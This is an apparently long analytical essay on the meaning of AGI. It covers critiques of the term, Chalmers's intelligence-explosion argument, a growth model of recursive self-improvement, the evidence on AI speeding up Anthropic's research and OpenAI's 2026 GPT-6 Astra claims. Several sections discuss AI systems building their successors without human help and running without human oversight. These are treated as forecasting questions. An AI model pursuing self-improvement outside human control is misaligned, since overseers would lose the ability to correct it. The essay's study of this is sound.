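- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides which goal the field adopts.
- **Generality debt:** developers call a tool general and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion:** experts in other fields, and the people whom AI affects, have little say in its goals.

The word "generality" is an example of this harmful vagueness. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and its performance on data unlike anything in its training. They cite a finding that most papers leave the intended meaning unspecified, even when the argument depends on it.

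They recommend many specific goals instead of one general goal. Their history of the field supports this. For decades researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Researchers with more varied goals might have found the mistake sooner.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the alternative of keeping the term and defining AGI better. They credit Morris and colleagues, who proposed the DeepMind levels, with bringing disagreements into the open, and admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "generality" would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined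 them.

The first of these arguments counts only against AGI as a goal, since researchers can forecast AGI without making it the purpose of AI research. The argument about hype does count against the word, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support it with examples rather than by comparing research that uses the term with similar research that doesn't, so it is hard to tell how much harm the word itself does. They suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as open to interpretation as AGI.

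Goldfeder and colleagues also want to replace AGI as the field's goal. They expect critics to call this a quarrel about semantics, and they answer that semantics matter a great deal when a term states the aim of an entire field. That seems right, but semantics matter less when the term is only a rough description.

### AGI as a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that meeting even an agreed definition of AGI wouldn't be an important event. They say the atomic bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and because it affected the war almost immediately. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear or its effects as immediate.

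Critics' main reason for dropping the term is that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. If AI follows the same pattern, the world will look much the same the day after a system crosses the AGI threshold as it did the day before.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this also explains why there are so many definitions. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system, and the effects depend heavily on what people let the system do. An AI with all the knowledge of a medical researcher couldn't do the whole job if nobody allowed it to run large experiments on patients. They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

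A label can be useful even if it is applied late. Economists, for example, often identify a recession months after it has begun. Forecasters can also wait for a late answer to a question. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event" was too strong when they made it, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still tied commercial rights to such a declaration.

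They make an exception for recursive self-improvement. They doubt it will produce unlimited acceleration, but accept that they could be wrong and that it might cause sudden changes, so they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture it, which is true of most human-level and capability-based definitions, but not of those that use self-improvement as the threshold. Their argument therefore counts against treating a single level of general ability as a turning point, but has little force against a graded scale, which can be used to describe progress without predicting a sudden change at any level.

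### Generality depends on the tasks

The argument in *The Relativity of AGI* is more radical. Its author, Angshul Majumdar, claims that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker adds several details. He writes the full statement as:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

- A is the AI system.
- T is the set of tasks it might face.
- μ is the task distribution, meaning how often each task comes up.
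- Π is the rule for scoring its performance.
- B is its budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and outside tools.

A system has to meet nine conditions, including succeeding on at least a stated share of tasks drawn from μ (breadth), learning new tasks quickly and judging its own chances of success accurately.

Majumdar first shows that the verdict depends on μ. If a system does one task well and another badly, it passes a test that contains only the first and fails a test that contains only the second. More realistic tests can also give conflicting verdicts. An assistant that is excellent at office work but useless at designing plumbing will seem more or less general depending on how often plumbing comes up.

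This is correct, but many useful measurements depend on conditions. A car's fuel consumption depends on the driver and the road, so regulators set a standard test and buyers compare the results. AGI could have a standard test too, if people agreed on the tasks. Majumdar's proof also relies on tests with a single task, which nobody would use to measure generality. It doesn't show that two broad and sensible lists of tasks would often give different results.

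He next claims that a system can lose its status as AGI through an "arbitrarily small" change in the tasks. The proof mixes in tasks that the system fails, but it works only if their share is larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, he has to replace more than 5% of them, or just over 4% if the system already failed on 1%. Only a system that was barely passing could lose its status through a tiny change.

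Majumdar also argues that AGI is undecidable. He relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can examine the code of every possible program and always correctly determine whether it behaves in a given way. He concludes that no AI can reliably certify that it or its successor is AGI, and that plans for recursive self-improvement that need such a certificate are "ill-posed".

This matters little in practice. Rice's theorem rules out a method that is always right about every program, but examiners only need to test particular systems. If a system succeeds on 970 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from μ, its true success rate is probably between about 96% and 98%. The theorem also covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited budgets. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner could in principle try every task. An AI designing its successor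 would need only good evidence of improvement, which is all human developers have.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence. This distinction also weakens much of Majumdar's argument, because few people who say "AGI" mean a machine that succeeds under every possible set of conditions. Majumdar's argument is strongest against claims that leave the conditions out. He calls AGI timelines "category errors", which is a fair criticism of "AGI by 2030" on its own, but a forecast that names the tasks, the pass mark and the budget would satisfy his requirements.

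### A contested concept

Aguilera Briones thinks part of the disagreement comes from the kind of concept AGI is. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested" concepts, over which competent people disagree without end. Gallie's examples came from politics, art and morality. Calling a country democratic partly describes it and partly praises it, so people can agree on every fact about its elections and still argue about the label.

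"Intelligence" also combines description with praise. Aguilera Briones doesn't decide whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that people with rival uses of the term recognise a shared example. His argument relies only on the prediction that better evidence about what AI can do won't settle the dispute by itself.

Disagreement over what "AGI" means isn't a reason to drop the term. People also disagree about what "democracy" means, but they still find the word useful, and hardly anyone would apply it to an absolute monarchy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the view that disagreement over "privacy" helps the concept adapt to new technology.

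Aguilera Briones instead proposes a procedure for judging definitions before anyone uses them to judge a machine. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, with written reasons and no total score. He applied it to five definitions, each of a different kind.

| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear about comparator | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
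| Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

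The simple definition at the top does badly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the humans used for comparison afterwards. Chollet's definition gets only "partial" for stability because ARC-AGI-2 is much harder than the first version of the test, so scores on the two are hard to compare.

A separate audit examines who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. This addresses the political objection more directly than a new term would, because a company could write an excellent test and still be the wrong body to announce that its own product had passed.

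Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other people might give different ratings. He also admits that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his approach. He argues in his defence that the procedure doesn't certify any system as AGI and that anyone can challenge its criteria.

The procedure is worth the trouble only when something depends on the label, such as a contract or a regulation. As Aguilera Briones points out, researchers can study deceptive behaviour in AI systems without deciding whether any of them is AGI.

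### Problems with the replacements

Many of these objections also apply to the terms that might replace AGI. Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" is a system that can, among other things, prove unsolved theorems and write "extremely good novels". Readers will disagree about which novels are extremely good, and the term comes from the head of a company that sells AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that Amodei mixes what the system can do with what people allow it to do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Two copies of the same model could have different permissions, so only one would fit the whole description.

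Toner suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's. She admits that the term is just as fuzzy as AGI and useful mainly because such AI is further away, so it may well become less useful as AI improves. Graded scales replace a single line with several, each of which needs a set of tasks and a comparator. This resolves the objection about milestones, but not Majumdar's point that the result depends on the tasks.

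Toner's narrower terms work better because each one identifies a change with a clear consequence. "Fully automated AI R&D" could lead to an intelligence explosion. "Self-sufficient AI" could keep running without people to supply its energy or chips. "AI that is as adaptable as humans" could cause massive and permanent job losses, although the term doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

Some purposes don't require a general term. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the ten-domain definition, told an audience in February 2026 that AGI may not be the next big breakthrough because AI's abilities are so jagged, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He also warned that AI might already have dangerous capabilities and called for careful scientific evaluation of them. A government worried about cyberattacks can test a model's hacking skills without deciding whether the model is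 AGI. But a list of such tests doesn't describe how broad a system's abilities are, and people who want to discuss that will still need a word for it.

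## Whether human-level AI and self-improving AI arrive together

It would hardly matter which event people called AGI if AI matched people and began improving itself in the same year, but if the events came ten years apart, two people who agreed on all the facts could still date AGI ten years apart. Good and Yudkowsky expected general ability to come first and self-improvement to follow from it. In 2010 Chalmers turned this expectation into an argument with separate premises, so readers can check how strongly the argument links the two events.

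### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
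4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. He calls such obstacles "defeaters", and his examples include a nuclear war, a ban and a lack of interest.

He gives two reasons for premise 1. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

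Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain may have the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The progress of language models since 2010 supports him.

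Premise 3 is a more exact version of Good's idea. It rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that design skill keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. Under this thesis, if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest machine would be about 107 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one (1.1^49).

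Chalmers gives a reason to expect self-improving AI to follow human-level AI, but he leaves open how long after it would arrive. People could do all the work of getting from AI to AI+. Machines take over the design work only in premise 3, when they are already more intelligent than any living person. By Chalmers's definitions, that could be decades after the first human-level machine.

### Where the argument can fail

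The proportionality thesis fails if each generation brings a smaller gain than the last. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious potential flaw in the argument. He replies that fairly small differences in ability can have enormous effects, since Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. But his example shows only that extra ability mattered a great deal once. The next equally large increase in ability might achieve less, because someone has already invented the computer.

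Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible growth assumptions and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. He is arguing against the strong claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to take over AI research, with more modest results.

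The argument also depends on a scale on which "10% more intelligent" makes sense. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he limits it to scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence.

Different abilities may not improve together. Machines might keep getting better at programming without improving at science or diplomacy. They might also be able to build better successors but never do so, because energy runs short, a government forbids it or their designers have made them disinclined to. Chalmers thinks disinclination or deliberate prevention is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

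### Self-improvement first

Chalmers has a second version of the argument that doesn't mention general intelligence. It requires only one ability that grows as machines use it to build their successors, and he suggests programming as an example. Other abilities grow with it only if they depend on it. He says the process could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, although in 2010 his clearest example of a system able to start it was the human one.

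This version shows how self-improvement could come before human-level AI. A research system might also lack abilities other than physical skill. For example, a system that can't store memories, like GPT-5, could still save its results in files and read them at the start of the next session.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open research problem, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, and they reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People had also written the scoring rules and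 chosen the problem, and building a successor involves deciding which problems to work on.

How long AI could remain in this uneven state depends on what it lacks. Memory is largely a software problem, so automated researchers could work on it directly. They wouldn't need the missing ability themselves if they could build a system that had it. Physical skill would probably take longer, because somebody has to manufacture robots and test them in the real world. Anthropic expects robotics to follow automated research quickly, but it also says greater intelligence can't speed up some things, such as finding out what a drug does over decades of use. AI could therefore meet a definition of AGI that covers only mental tasks well before it meets one that includes physical work.

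### Human level first

Whether AI could reach human level long before it improves itself depends on which humans it is compared with. A typical adult can't design a language model, so a machine that only matched a typical adult couldn't either. A definition that requires expert performance at all mental work includes AI research, so a system could do that research by the time it qualified as AGI. A rapid acceleration in AI progress could still come later.

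Self-improving AI could arrive later than human-level AI if the system is expensive to run. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers builds a system as good as any of them but has only enough chips to run 100 copies. The laboratory has human-level AI, but its research staff has effectively grown by just 10%.

Experiments could also delay the work, as Amdahl's law implies. An AI that planned a project instantly would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

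Finally, each new discovery could be harder to make than the last. The pace of progress would then depend on which grew faster, the number of AI researchers or the difficulty of the problems.

### A simple growth model

The following equation describes that race between research effort and difficulty:

dS/dt = R^a × S^(1−b)

- S is the quality of the software, meaning how much AI can do on a given set of chips.
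- dS/dt is the speed at which S increases over time.
- R is research effort.
- a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 52% faster (2^0.6 = 1.52).
- b measures how much harder improvement becomes as the software gets better. If b is 0.4, the same effort produces about 24% less percentage growth after S has doubled (2^−0.4 = 0.76).

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, R^a / S^b. While people do the research, R depends mainly on how many researchers a company can hire. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much of it, R is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), so progress accelerates only if a is greater than b. Each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

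The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | a = b | a = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | The same | 1.15 times |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

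AI does all the research in every column, including the last, where progress slows down. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration.

In the accelerating case, the time between doublings shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would occur in less than eight years. This is physically impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Chalmers quotes a more extreme version from Yudkowsky in 1996, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months. That is the same model with a = 1 and b = 0, which assumes that extra effort is never wasted and discoveries never get harder. Both assumptions seem much too optimistic.

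*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists, uses a series of simple models to study the same process. In a note for METR, two of the economists say they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". In the equation above, this means asking whether a is greater than b. Of the links in the feedback loop, they are least sure how much an improvement in AI models speeds up the discovery of better methods. They describe their own numerical estimates as very loose.

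The two economists also list reasons why progress might accelerate for a while and then slow down. Companies could run short of data, chips or experiments, or AI could become better at research without improving much at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### With a fixed supply of chips

So far the model has treated research effort as a single quantity, but researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that separates the two:

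R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better software still increases L, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, but C stays the same. R then grows only as S^0.55, and progress accelerates only if 0.55 × a is greater than b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, 0.55 × a is only 0.33, so progress slows slightly. Each doubling takes about 1.05 times as long as the last, compared with 0.87 times without the fixed supply of chips.

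The formula assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing experiments that need less of it. If it can't, R stops growing once every chip is in use, and each doubling takes 1.32 (2^0.4) times as long as the last.

A company would probably respond by buying more chips, and AI might help it afford them. Tom Davidson and three colleagues include this kind of feedback in a 2026 paper that Cunningham quotes. In their model, advances in one field speed up research in others, as when better AI helps engineers design better chips, and economic growth pays for further investment. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if a were smaller than b, although this help would take longer to arrive because chip factories take years to build.

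### Anthropic's internal figures

The essay Anthropic published in June 2026 contains some of the most detailed public figures on how far a company has automated its own research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures measure the amount of code, not its value.

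Anthropic also tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and having it make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test compares models fairly because they all do the same task. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

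Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged which choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Because the test used only moments when the person had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

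In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would have been without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the evidence on Mythos's effect on AI research "extremely limited".

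Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", as Scientific American reported. His suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, but it doesn't explain away the results of the optimisation test. A stronger objection is that the essay measures work inside the company rather than how fast its models improve.

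### METR's assessment

Five months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed that gap. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

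They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The estimate depends heavily on which explanation is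 right.

The public can't check the rest of the case and has to rely on the assessors' judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible because a list of methods that work would be valuable to a competitor.

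There is some reason to trust that judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The assessors also disclosed that one of them had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. They acknowledged that they might lose access in future if they criticised a company's redactions.

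### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can progress faster without any self-improvement. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A doubling of speed can therefore come from a new training method. Anthropic's recent progress is compared with a period that began in March 2024, almost all of it after that earlier speed-up. This makes the new doubling more impressive, but doesn't show what caused it.

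METR's team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny adds that the team thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025 and was confident it did not come from faster growth in training compute.

Training compute is the computing power used to make a model, as distinct from the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments. He estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. With the weights in his formula, doubling the speed of software progress on a fixed supply of computers would require about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)). If the supply of computers also doubled, twice as much labour would be enough.

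Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made them more useful, AI also indirectly caused that part of the speed-up. But the distinction matters for the future, because a process that needs ever more computers will slow down if the company can't get them.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster AI must have made the researchers. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these are equally important, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when progress is faster, so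 she puts today's figure at roughly ten times.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a figure of about twelve times. The two numbers are close, but their agreement only weakly supports either one. Her calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of the doubling and that computing power for experiments did not grow unusually fast. If Tadepalli is right about the computing power, the researchers' true speed-up could be much smaller.

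### Speed-up, autonomy and acceleration

All this is good evidence that AI speeds up human researchers, which is the weakest meaning of recursive self-improvement. Even by the lowest published estimates, progress is faster than before, and no one seriously disputes that AI accounts for some of the speedup.

According to Bot Mutiny, however, the assessors found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. Recursive self-improvement, in the sense of an AI system building its successor without human help, had not begun at Anthropic by October 2026.

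It is much harder to tell whether each improvement now brings the next one sooner. Over a single year, progress at a steady rate twice the old one looks the same as the start of an endless acceleration. In the growth model, AI could cause a large jump in research effort when companies first adopt it, and progress could then speed up or slow down depending on a and b. Cotra argues that the benefit from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed, because the remaining discoveries are harder.

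Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that the assessors saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most direct public evidence that a might be greater than b, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz also points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt is a well-informed sceptic, so his underestimate is a reason to take rapid acceleration more seriously, though one year can't establish a trend.

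### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, defines when automated research becomes a serious concern. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automated research, rather than computing power or some other input, is the cause.

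Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI's effect on the pace of the company's research as large but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just under two times and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

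Anthropic then wrote in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November 2026, it stated that it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The announcement is about acceleration, so it doesn't mean that Claude can build its successor. Nor does it prove to a forecaster that progress has already doubled, because the policy also counts an expected doubling. That is sensible for a safety rule, since a warning is more useful before the event. Cotra thinks the published assessment shows that the company had already crossed the threshold. Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition less certain, although the word "plausible" sets a low standard.

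### What would settle the question

Researchers would have to test the same system for both human-level ability and self-improvement to find out whether they arrive together. They could measure many of its mental abilities and also let it run part of a laboratory for some months without human help. If it built a better model but could not learn a new game or remember last week's work, self-improvement would have come first. If it matched experts at nearly everything but did not speed up research, human-level AI would have come first. Either result would apply only to the definition of human-level AI the researchers chose.

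It could take about three years to tell whether progress will keep accelerating, because the difference would be small at first and measurements are imprecise. With the numbers in the growth model, the first three doublings take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months if a is greater than b, and 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months if a is smaller. The upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up is nearly twice the lower end.

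Experiments could be quicker. A laboratory could give the same research problem to separate groups of AI agents, vary each group's size and computing power, and compare their progress. This would show how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computers, which determines whether a fixed supply of chips would stop an acceleration. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make the case for experiments in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an essay in Cunningham's collection.

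AI companies already hold some of the missing data. The economists who wrote for METR have published a list of figures they would like the companies to release. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are the information needed to estimate a and b. If the company considers them too valuable to publish, it could let several independent groups analyse them separately and publish only their conclusions.

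## Whether AGI has arrived: one 2026 model judged by each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said that AGI had arrived. Their claims are a good case for comparing the definitions, because both concern the same model and much of the evidence about it is public.

### The September 2026 claims

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing for the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

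Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge Astra for themselves. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), which gave users little to judge Astra by because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

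On 6 September Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X, "AGI has arrived," in a post congratulating a customer. According to The Next Web (2026), he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

In March, Huang had used a definite test, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but Fortune (2026) points out that his September post didn't mention it. Nobody had yet seen an AI agent, or one person using an AI model, build such a company.

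Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). His position is closer to Brockman's than it sounds, since a "spiritual concept" is also hard to define. None of the three men gave a test that Astra could have failed. Gary Marcus, the AI critic who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

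### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman drew attention to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test of learning. The earlier versions used static puzzles, but this one uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

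ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it keeps and which tools it can use. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history of a long game.

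With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with little reasoning and 62.7% with the most. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. Astra therefore seems to have been limited mainly by losing track of what it had already worked out, rather than by too little reasoning.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, and it shows how well a model decides what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 99.9% score is probably closer to the performance customers get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the changed settings better match real-world performance and don't specifically target this test.

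The Next Web headlined its article on the gap *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is a little unfair, because the harness preserved Astra's own reasoning and didn't supply any answers. The question is whether a test should allow such help, and Hendrycks and colleagues also differ from Burnell and colleagues on this.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, which makes Astra's result more impressive. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

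Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and a set of games covers only a small part of that. Its caution deserves some weight, because the foundation would get a lot of attention if it announced that its test had detected AGI.

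### Mathematics and office work

OpenAI published results on many other tests. The four below show how uneven they are.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer to complete tasks, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete hard tasks for AI agents, which OpenAI groups with computer use | 53.6% | 59.3% |
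| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes across simulated office programs | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Epoch AI reports that all models together had solved only 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 mathematics problems by January 2026. Eight months later, Astra came close to full marks on a revised version of the set. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best figure of 240.

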